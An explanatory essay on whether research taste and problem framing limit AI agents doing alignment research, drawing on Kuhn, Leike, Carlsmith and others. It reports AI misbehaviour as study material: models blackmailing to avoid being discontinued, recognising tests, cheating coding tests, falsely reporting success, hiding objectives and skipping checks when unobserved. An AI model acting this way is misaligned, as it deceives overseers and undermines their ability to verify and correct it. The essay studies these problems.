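# Research taste and problem framing as a limit on AI systems doing alignment research

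## Alignment research, research taste and fields without a paradigm

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as intended and to find out whether they do. Capabilities research tries to make the same systems more able or cheaper. AI agents already do much of the hands-on work in both. Jan Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all research code at Anthropic, its developer. At the start of 2025, people there still wrote most of that code by hand. Choosing what the code should test is a different kind of work and draws on two abilities. Research taste is skill at telling, before the work is done, which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Problem framing is turning a vague concern into a precise question whose answer would bear on that concern.

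### A capabilities project and an alignment project

Suppose a team wants a language model to predict text better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The team's measure, cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

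With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a cross-entropy loss L of 0.69, and a model that gives it three quarters has a loss of 0.29. To lower L, the team changes the training data or the learning procedure, trains a model, measures L on text the model has not seen, and keeps the change if L fell. Repeating this is called hill-climbing, which means improving a fixed score by trying changes and keeping those that help. A problem is outcome-gradable if a program can score any proposed solution, which makes hill-climbing possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls such areas "number go up" domains, with cross-entropy loss as the standard example, although for loss a lower number is better. Carlsmith adds that capabilities researchers also need creativity, hypotheses and taste, so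 the contrast with alignment is one of degree.

In test scenarios, several leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued, which is one form of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In an alignment project on this problem, Leike's colleagues, chiefly Jon Kutasov, wrote example responses for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and synthetic data for the model that assigns the rewards. Leike reported that the rate of agentic misalignment was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards.

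Unlike a very good value of L, that zero is a proxy for what researchers care about, which is whether a deployed model takes harmful actions. Nobody can safely measure that directly by putting an untrusted model in a position to do serious harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers instead have to use honesty tests, deliberately misaligned practice models and readings of a network's internal signals, and then judge what these imply. A model might behave well because it recognises the test. Leike's team investigated this for Claude Opus 4.5, found a training dataset that caused much of the recognition, and removed it. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike's best guess is that recognition explains only a small part of the improvement. A capabilities team measuring L has much less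 need for guesses of this kind.

According to Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, both on average and in the worst case.

### Where taste enters a project

Empirical projects in both fields go through roughly the same stages. The table lists questions that a team studying blackmail could face.

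| Stage | What the researcher has to settle or do | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Does this misbehaviour deserve months of work, or does another matter more? | Taste |
| State it precisely | What counts as blackmail, and in which situations? | Taste (problem framing) |
| Pick a measure | Which scenarios, and how to score the transcripts? | Taste |
| Plan experiments | Which change to try first, and against what comparison? | Taste |
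| Run them | Write code, generate data, train and test models | Execution |
| Interpret the results | Has the model changed, or has it learned to spot the test? | Taste, with some execution |
| Decide what next | Continue, change direction or stop? | Taste |

Real research projects often return to earlier stages. Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation (reducing the findings to a few well-supported claims). Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute what they do, and has supervised more than twenty papers. In Nanda's experience, a project often starts with a question as loose as "what changes in a model when developers train it to chat?", and most of the exploration goes into finding the right kind of question. Turning that question into a sharp hypothesis is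 then often easy.

The work in the execution row also requires judgement. In automated red teaming, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this involves choosing which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to read a given transcript and what to report. They imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Leike, however, said that taste-based decisions take up "a very small fraction" of the time the team spends on alignment research.

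### What taste consists of

The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* entry defines the term as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Nanda's *My Research Process* defines it more broadly, as the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, and breaks it into parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an anomaly matters or that pursuing an idea would waste time. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field. In interpretability, this means knowing how the networks work, what earlier studies found, and which techniques suit which questions. Nanda also includes a strategic picture of which problems matter, and enough conviction to get through setbacks.

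On this account, intuition comes from feedback, much as a neural network learns from data. A researcher makes a decision, sees how it turns out, and adjusts. Feedback on the design of one experiment may arrive within hours or days, but feedback on the choice of a problem can take months or years, so a researcher gets few examples and learns slowly. A mentor speeds up learning by giving answers early, and Nanda advises students to predict the mentor's answer before asking. Papers also help, but they are a biased sample because failures are seldom published. People usually become confident well before they become right, and taste often transfers poorly between fields.

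This is one experienced researcher's description, and no measurement backs it. But it usefully predicts that someone could have good taste in experiments and poor taste in problems, because each is learned from different feedback. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a person's or a model's taste as a single quantity.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Researchers in an established field don't have to supply all of this judgement alone. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of why in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "normal science" to mean research that builds on past achievements which a community accepts as its foundation. An achievement such as Newton's *Opticks* serves as a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to solve. According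 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging a solution. That covers a good part of the taste column in the table above. Kuhn also thought that researchers absorb much of this from shared examples without being able to state it as rules, which is consistent with Nanda's account of intuition.

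Before a field has such a foundation, rival schools compete. Students of light before Newton disagreed on whether it was particles, a change in the medium between object and eye, or something the eye itself helped to produce. Each writer had to build the subject from scratch, could choose freely which observations to explain, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn granted that these people were scientists and that they made discoveries, but their efforts added up to less than they might have.

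In the early eighteenth century, researchers studying electricity had no theory to help them judge which facts mattered, so all of them seemed about equally relevant. Early accounts almost never mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after flying to it, because the bounce looked mechanical. Repulsion later turned out to be a basic electrical effect. Progress came from a school with a narrow idea, that electricity was a fluid. Some of its experimenters tried to bottle the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did the most to persuade other researchers to accept the fluid theory, although it never quite explained how two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

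In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised one point that bears on alignment. He now held that the early schools also have paradigms, since their members share beliefs, methods and examples, and that a mature field gains a particular kind of paradigm. This kind picks out hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution and, in his view, all but guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed.

### How far alignment fits the description

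Researchers often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", and the word fits some of the field. Dovetail, a research group working on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are), says on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that the area has no agreed concepts, theories or methods. The group does see agreement on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm, and many of its own projects look for definitions.

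The study of scheming is much more experimental, but its definitions are also unsettled. Bowkis and colleagues say that a model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Carlsmith's earlier, narrower definition covers only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that hid a minor aim from its users without seeking power would be scheming only under the wider definition, so a study of how often models scheme could report very different rates depending on which definition it used. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it. It argues that scheming studies often lack a stated theory of what they are looking for, and lack construct validity, meaning that it is unclear whether the test measures what it is supposed to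 measure. Many rely on elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to draw out bad behaviour.

Elsewhere the methods are fairly settled. Researchers have benchmarks for honesty and harmlessness, red teaming, and post-training (further training, on examples and rewards, after a model has learned to predict text). Leike names several areas with working measures. One is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to draw a model into misbehaving and another model scores the result; Leike calls it very imperfect and still the best available. Another is performance gap recovered, used when a weak model's labels serve to train a stronger one:

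$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A team can improve PGR incrementally, as it would any other score.

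Carlsmith regards much empirical alignment research as normal science, comparable to work in biology or physics. The rest is conceptual research, such as theories of agency, threat models and overall safety strategies, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Some conceptual questions become empirical over time. For example, ideas about deceptive models were once pure theory but became testable as models improved. But Carlsmith also reports that some people consider conceptual work basically the only alignment research that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant. This resembles the disagreements in optics before Newton, when the field had no paradigm.

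Researchers who share methods may still not share standards of proof. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten the true share could be as high as 28%, though such checks would still be uncommon.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic. Nanda says it is, meaning that there is no standard method people can memorise and apply. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, replies that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience. It includes the idea that networks represent things across many neurons, and the practices of finding which inputs excite a neuron most and disabling part of a network to see what that part does. On this view,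 the field is in what Kuhn called a crisis, with no satisfactory definition of its basic unit, the "feature". Sharkey concedes that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

Part of this disagreement is about what "pre-paradigmatic" means. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, a forum discussion, doubted that people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic share any precise meaning, or that most of them have read Kuhn. In the comments under Sharkey's post, one reader suspected that they mostly mean the field lacks a *good* paradigm, and Sharkey was unsure that the answer should change what anyone works on. Kuhn's own revision helps here because it shifts the question from whether a field has a paradigm to what its paradigm can do. In the useful sense, a field lacks a paradigm when its researchers do not yet share problems,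 methods and standards of success. By that definition, alignment varies by area, with post-training close to normal science and the theory of agency closer to early research on electricity. Kuhn's examples were also sciences that aim to discover things, while alignment aims to build something, so researchers could fully agree on the puzzles and still not know whether solving them makes a system safe.

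### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

For automation, it helps to sort research tasks by how well people can check them. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could write exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but almost everyone gets it right. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. The main example Bowkis and colleagues give is deciding how much a good result on a proxy, such as an honesty test, reveals about whether an advanced model is aligned.

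They also put steering a body of research in this last class, which means that people themselves are bad at judging the most strategic part of taste. They cite an example of a whole field misjudging: nineteenth-century physicists accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiment in 1887 and relativity theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. One famous error cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show that the human taste against which people measure AI systems can be wrong.

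An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Leike expects that if these agents have weak taste, developers could train them on examples of good judgement, or let them try many things and filter the findings. Bowkis and colleagues expect that on hard-to-supervise tasks the agents would make errors that look convincing to the people filtering the findings. One open question is whether the need for taste and problem framing makes alignment research harder to automate than mature machine learning engineering, where the field supplies both the problem and a way to score solutions. Another is whether more experiments or better training can make up for the judgement that AI systems lack.

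## Why a field without agreed problems could be harder to automate

People who expect alignment research to resist automation usually argue from feedback. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems improve fastest at work where developers can get cheap, reliable feedback.
2. Capabilities research supplies such feedback through losses and benchmarks.
3. Alignment researchers have to rely on proxies, and they disagree about how much those proxies reveal.
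4. Judgement about alignment research therefore gets little training signal that anyone can trust.
5. Researchers cannot count on trial and error to repair bad judgement, because a mistake may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous model.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute points out that there is no common unit for comparing the speed of alignment and capabilities research. The conclusion is about timing, because researchers need to be able to align models of a given ability before such models arrive. Agents could make alignment research ten times faster and still leave it too late if they speed up capabilities research even more.

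### How much improvement depends on feedback

Developers who can score work can train a model on the score. Even without training, Carlsmith notes, they can keep adjusting the system and check whether its work improves. The score does not have to be exact. Leike, then at OpenAI, recalled in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that training on people's opinions of summaries gave the first convincing proof that developers could optimise a goal too vague to write down. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, then needed only about 50,000 human comparisons to gain as much in human preference scores as it would have from being made more than 100 times larger.

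Those were fuzzy tasks that people mostly judge correctly. Bowkis and colleagues explain models' skill at writing in the same way, and they don't expect it to carry over to tasks that people judge badly. Leike's experience at Anthropic gives this view some support. According to *Alignment is not solved*, the team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the lack of progress may partly reflect which tasks were available.

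Models also behave worse where checking is harder. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from April 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

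There is also evidence against this view. Nobody can grade philosophy by its results, yet Carlsmith, a philosopher, found the leading models of early 2025 better at it than most smart undergraduates. Some skill evidently carries over from work with good feedback to work without it. It is hard to say how much, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) makes this criticism of HCAST, a set of tasks for testing AI agents, and warns that such benchmarks may overstate what models can do on long projects.

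### Capabilities research needs taste too

If a lack of research taste limits AI systems in alignment research, it should limit them in capabilities research too. An agent might agree with its user's mistaken theory of how to build more capable AI in order to please them, and the resulting plan would fail. Agents already cheat on the kind of coding that capabilities research depends on. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring because such problems slow capabilities research and give companies a commercial reason to solve them. Companies also want to automate biology and other sciences in which results need interpretation, and methods developed there might transfer to alignment. This is only partly reassuring, because mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and the methods may come too late.

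Griffin identifies a difference that holds despite this reply. Research ideas are hard to judge in isolation, but a good capabilities idea eventually improves a benchmark score. Commercial work offers similar feedback. A company could train an AI system to maximise the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole firm by any legal means. Each version gives more direct feedback than the last but carries more financial and legal risk. Even the firm-wide version might allow several rounds of learning. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback would not itself be catastrophic, not that building such a system would be safe.

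Capabilities research therefore has a better way to judge research taste than alignment research does. A capabilities team with poor taste wastes computing power and eventually finds out. This feedback can be slow and sparse, but it is probably still a large advantage.

### An outcome nobody can safely observe

In many fields, researchers have to trade direct feedback against safety. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. For alignment, as Griffin puts it, the direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the model. The safest substitute is to ask human evaluators whether research looks good, but their judgement is a poor target for optimisation.

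All this applies much better to future systems than to present ones. Millions of people use current models and notice when the models lie or cheat, so developers can correct the behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues grant that misalignment in the models of early 2026 was often easy to catch, because the models wrote down their intentions or did something obviously deceptive. Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce.

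Researchers disagree about how far lessons from today's models carry over to models that outperform people. Griffin thinks the prospects of automated alignment research depend heavily on the answer. Leike acknowledged in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that researchers disagree about whether current measures point in the right direction, but added that they can at least verify progress on shorter-term goals. So an agent can get plenty of feedback on whether it reduced cheating in today's model, but hardly any on whether this was the right problem to study.

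### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program give two examples of safety work that developers cannot score automatically: forecasting the risks of future systems, and detecting deception, which requires deciding what a model believes and intends. Developers could instead train agents on human approval. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe what might then go wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

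They imagine a series of increasingly capable agents. Copies of Agent N work with people to study Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Early on, people choose the targets and interpret the results. Later, agents invent the measures, propose research directions and write more of the assessments, while people review the work much as a funding body would. If an agent's measure is flawed, every later study that optimises it inherits the flaw.

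In this scheme, a project could fail to find a solution, and everyone would know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks successful but is wrong. They expect its errors to be harder to find than those in human research.

Training agents for reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. If reviewers always spot a missing control group but never spot test questions that have leaked into the training data, the agents will learn to include the control group but will still leak the questions.

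Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. Language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle cues. If an agent writes a test for scheming, the model being tested might recognise the agent's style and so detect the test. A human reviewer would not think to check for this.

Human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. An agent might rely on unfamiliar concepts, or on a rule of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. Because agents produce so much work, reviewers will also feel pressure to hurry.

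These mechanisms are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often they operate. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so the difference is how strongly training pushes agents to do the same. Some mistakes might even be easier to catch because they look strange. A fair test would plant known errors in human and agent research and compare how many reviewers find in each. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

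### Ten papers that share an assumption

Sound papers can still lead to a bad safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the idea that an AI assistant behaves like one of the characters it learned to imitate in training. If that idea is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same way.

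An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. An assessor initially thinks Agent N+1 is equally likely to be scheming or not. Each of ten papers reports one test, which a non-scheming model always passes. The assessor gives the papers' shared assumption a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If it is false, the tests cannot detect scheming, so a scheming model passes them all. Agent N+1 passes all ten tests.

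A careless assessor treats the papers as independent, as though each had its own separate 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. A scheming model would then pass any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and all ten with probability

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

Starting from even odds, this gives a probability of scheming of 0.0025 / 1.0025, or about 0.25%. But the assumption is either true for all ten papers or false for all ten, so the correct probability that a scheming model passes every test is

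$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

The probability of scheming is then 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%, which is some 36 times the careless estimate, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. Ninety more papers like them would lower the careless estimate to practically zero, but the correct one only to 9.1%. A study that raised confidence in the assumption from 90% to 99% would lower the correct estimate after the original ten papers to about 1.1%. Noticing that the next project should test the assumption takes research taste, and an agent that just produces more papers of the same kind would miss it.

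In practice the assessor has no list of shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlations to agents that share weights and training data, to human reviewers with the same biases, and to common methods and concepts. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear linked. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns gradient hacking (influencing its own training to protect its aims), every paper that had ruled this out fails at once. An agent could make the papers easier to combine by picking out a few key ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers already draw networks of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which should help with the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

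### When trial and error works

Science mostly progresses even though individual scientists often make errors of judgment. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to iteration, in which researchers propose ideas, build on them and revise the ones that fail. Iteration works well in physics, where tests are often decisive, but less well in psychology, where they are not. In alignment, they argue, an overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. Researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment research at any given time is right or wrong.

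How serious this is depends on how abruptly models change. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way. A reader replying to Griffin likewise wrote that progress so far has been rapid but continuous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first failures may be small enough to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues' own scheme depends on small gaps between agents. But a small gain in ability can bring a large change in behaviour, for example when a model first becomes able to hide its aims. Learning from failures stops working only if the first serious failure is irreversible, and nobody can yet say how likely that is.

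### Disagreement is a different problem from verification

In a field without agreed problems, experts may disagree about what is worth doing, and they may also be unable to check whether finished work is right. Mathematics has plenty of the first difficulty and little of the second. Mathematicians choose problems largely by taste, and no proof can show that a conjecture was worth ten years of work. A mathematician with bad taste proves theorems that nobody wants, but others can still check the proofs, and a computer can do so if they are written in a formal language.

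Unlike alignment researchers, the physicists who accepted the aether agreed with one another, but they were wrong. More agreement among alignment researchers would likewise not prevent mistakes if they agreed on a bad proxy.

In alignment, a poorly chosen question can also make a correct answer misleading. If a team defines scheming too narrowly, readers may take a correctly measured rate near zero as evidence that the model is safe. Even with a formal proof, someone would have to decide whether the theorem captured anything that matters about a real model. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives a theorem-proving system as an example of a fairly safe AI tool for alignment research, because a proof checker would accept only valid proofs, but the checker would not test whether the theorem was relevant.

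In reply to a reader, Carlsmith was willing to say that ease of verification is what ultimately matters. That seems right for safety. Researchers' disagreement about which existing alignment work is good also makes it harder for developers to decide which human experts an agent should be trained to match. But developers could hedge by training agents on the judgement of several rival schools and supporting work from each. Hedging helps much less if nobody can verify the results, because researchers never learn which school was right.

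### Using checkable research to automate the rest

Carlsmith accepts much of the feedback argument but is still fairly hopeful. He proposes aiming first for what Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and use it to speed up the remaining work.

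Much of the research needed to get there is empirical work that Carlsmith counts as normal science, so people should be able to evaluate it. Once agents can do this research, they can run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, either by examining the work itself, perhaps with AI help, or by examining the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. For an AI system, the equivalent is to study how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't, and what can be learned about its aims from its internal workings.

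Carlsmith notes that experiments on evaluating philosophy or forecasting have too few known right answers, and that they might show that AI help improves human judgment only a little. A large team of average crowd workers would struggle to assess new research in string theory, even with the job split into small parts.

The handover raises a further difficulty. Before anyone can rely on the first automated researchers, someone has to combine many results into a case that these systems are safe. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual work, and the careless assessor of the ten papers went wrong at the same step. He is cautiously optimistic that getting this far will not take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If that is right, human researchers may be able to do the conceptual part of this first assessment themselves, and the plan looks reasonable. If it is wrong, they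 would need trustworthy AI judgement to carry out the assessment that is meant to establish whether AI judgement can be trusted.

### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Leike answers that people can judge research without doing it. In a 2023 interview, Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* makes the case at length. Checking a solution to a logic puzzle is usually easier than finding one. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

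The most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may be wrong.

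Leike also gives exceptions. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a nutritional supplement works, and the market is full of bad ones. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. Someone who controls the randomness used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. A reader of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) objected that if developers select research that looks promising to reviewers, they also select research that fools reviewers, and evaluation may then lose its advantage.

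Leike reasonably counters that if people cannot recognise sound alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else. Carlsmith replies that people have extra evidence about human colleagues, whom they can often trust to be trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get for AI systems, so people have to rely more on checking the work itself.

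Leike's argument is strongest for research that is at about human level and that nobody has designed to mislead, which is mostly the kind Leike has in mind. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also concedes that any measure of research quality will fail if developers optimise it too hard, though it may be useful for a while. Leike's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is mostly about how long such a measure would stay useful.

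### A young field may set a lower bar

A lack of settled methods could also make alignment research easier to automate. In an old field, people have usually made the easy discoveries and a newcomer has to compete with highly trained judgement, but simple ideas may still work in a young one. The blackmail project fits this, since the main lesson Leike draws in *Alignment is not solved* is that simple interventions work very well. Better prioritisation might also be unusually valuable. Leike thought in 2022 that it could make alignment work much more effective even without automating the engineering, though it was also the part Leike least wanted to hand to models that people did not yet trust.

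Human judgement is also weaker in this field. Carlsmith rates humanity's record on conceptual questions well below its record in the experimental sciences, and one reader of Griffin's note observed that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. An agent with mediocre taste might therefore match the experts sooner than it would in a mature science.

This seems a good reason to expect useful automated alignment research early, but it is less reassuring about the judgements that matter most. The easy successes so far have come mostly where researchers already had a measure, such as the rate of blackmail in a test. A young field also has few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback, which Carlsmith lists as a separate obstacle to automation. How good the research has to be depends on how dangerous the models are, even if human researchers are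 easy to match. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that a human-level automated researcher could work out how to align superintelligence if people could. An agent that only matched poor human judgement would solve the problem sooner only if that judgement was good enough to solve it.

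## Choosing a problem and stating it precisely

Researchers who worry that AI models might deceive people cannot measure deception until they decide what counts as deception. They write down candidate definitions and work out which measurement each one implies. They then have to ask what a positive or negative result would show, and how a model could do well on the test but might still deceive people. These last questions are easy to skip. Wang (2026) warns in *FirstResearch* that a research question from a language model may sound plausible without identifying the mechanism behind it or the observation that would prove it wrong.

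### Deception under three definitions

Suppose the concern is that a coding agent will mislead its developers about something important and that they will find out too late.

On one definition, a model deceives when it says something it believes to be false. MASK, an honesty test that appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, checks for this by asking the model a neutral question to learn what it believes, then asking again in a situation that rewards a different answer. If the two answers conflict, the model will probably lie under that kind of pressure. If they agree, the model may be honest, or it may have told the same lie twice. The test also misses a model that misleads people using only true statements.

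A second, wider definition of scheming is the covert pursuit of a hidden objective. To test for it, researchers give the model a task that includes an opportunity to serve some other aim, then search its actions and internal signals for evidence that it took the opportunity and concealed doing so. A positive result is alarming if the aim was the model's own. If researchers wrote the aim into the instructions, the result shows that the model can hide things, but not that it is inclined to. A negative result covers only the objectives and opportunities the researchers thought of. The definition also excludes models that mislead people out of habit.

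On a third definition, a model deceives when it behaves differently because it thinks nobody is watching. Researchers run the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring and compare the rates of misconduct:

$$D = P(\text{misconduct} \mid \text{seems unobserved}) - P(\text{misconduct} \mid \text{seems observed})$$

If D is large, good behaviour under observation is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. D is zero whenever the two rates are equal, even if both are 30%. The model may also realise that the absence of observers is staged, which is one reason Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests without mentioning it.

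The table shows how three invented coding agents would do on these tests.

| What the agent does | False statements | Hidden objective | Unobserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of habit, reports success in 30% of the tasks it knows it failed, watched or not | Fails | Passes | Passes (D = 0) |
| Secretly steers users towards one supplier's software, using only true statements, watched or not | Passes | Fails | Passes (D = 0) |
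| Skips tedious checks in 40% of unwatched tasks and 5% of watched ones, and admits it when asked | Passes | Passes | Fails (D = 0.35) |

A team that ran only the third test would find no deception in an agent that lies about almost a third of its failures. Running all three tests is better, but someone still has to decide which one deserves months of refinement, and the choice depends on what people fear. A company that sells a coding assistant may care most about false reports. Researchers who worry about models seizing power will care more about hidden objectives, and anyone who relies on behavioural tests has a reason to study D.

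### Africa's four categories

A language model can list definitions like these in seconds. Judging which one captures the concern is harder. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this judgement is now the main constraint on alignment research. Africa considers how easily people can verify a task's output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to occur together, so Africa groups the work into four categories.

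| Category | Example in alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Run a set of safety tests on a new model | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6–12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a domain | Design a new test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Steady progress, probably slower in theory than in experimental machine learning |
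| C. Formalisation | Define deceptive alignment well enough to trust a test of it | Modest help, perhaps a factor of two, with no step change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Decide what the field should work on | Help at the margins; probably the last to be automated |

Problem framing falls mostly in category C and problem choice mostly in D. Africa reports that researchers on three of the five agendas under consideration say they have not found the right crisp questions. Africa thinks AI is useful here for proposing, say, 20 formalisations for a person to evaluate. The 18-month forecast runs until September 2027, so it is too early to score it.

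Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "Thin!" and asks readers to suggest a good benchmark. Category A has many benchmark scores to extrapolate from, but the evidence for C is mostly conversations with researchers, who might blame the question when they are stuck for some other reason. For D, Africa relies largely on the fact that even optimists about automating experiments have not claimed that AI can do this work. The factor of two is therefore a guess by someone close to the research, and Africa describes two ways it could be wrong. New tools might quickly derive testable predictions from a formalisation, which would give category C the feedback it lacks. Taste might also be a search that people do by intuition and that a model with enough reasoning ability could do explicitly.

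*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues instead that automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity. Africa could accept much of this, since both arguments imply that more capable models would not be enough by themselves.

### Tractable problems and important ones

People may also choose problems badly. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most researchers in the field work on problems they can make progress on and neglect the ones that plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

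Wentworth's explanation doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. People who attack the hardest problems usually have little to show after a year. Others persuade themselves that something easier is also important, get results, publish them and attract funding and students. After a few rounds, most of the field works on easier problems, and new researchers think those problems are what alignment is about. In the deception example, we would expect many papers on false statements, which researchers can test with questions and answers, and fewer on hidden objectives that a model formed by itself.

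Defenders of tractable work can reply that it is how researchers find out they are wrong. Someone who spends years on a hard problem without feedback may be no closer to solving it than someone working on easier problems, and will find it harder to notice the lack of progress. Easier problems can also lead to important ones, as the attempts to bottle electricity did. Wentworth's judgement about which problems are decisive is also untested, and many researchers reject it.

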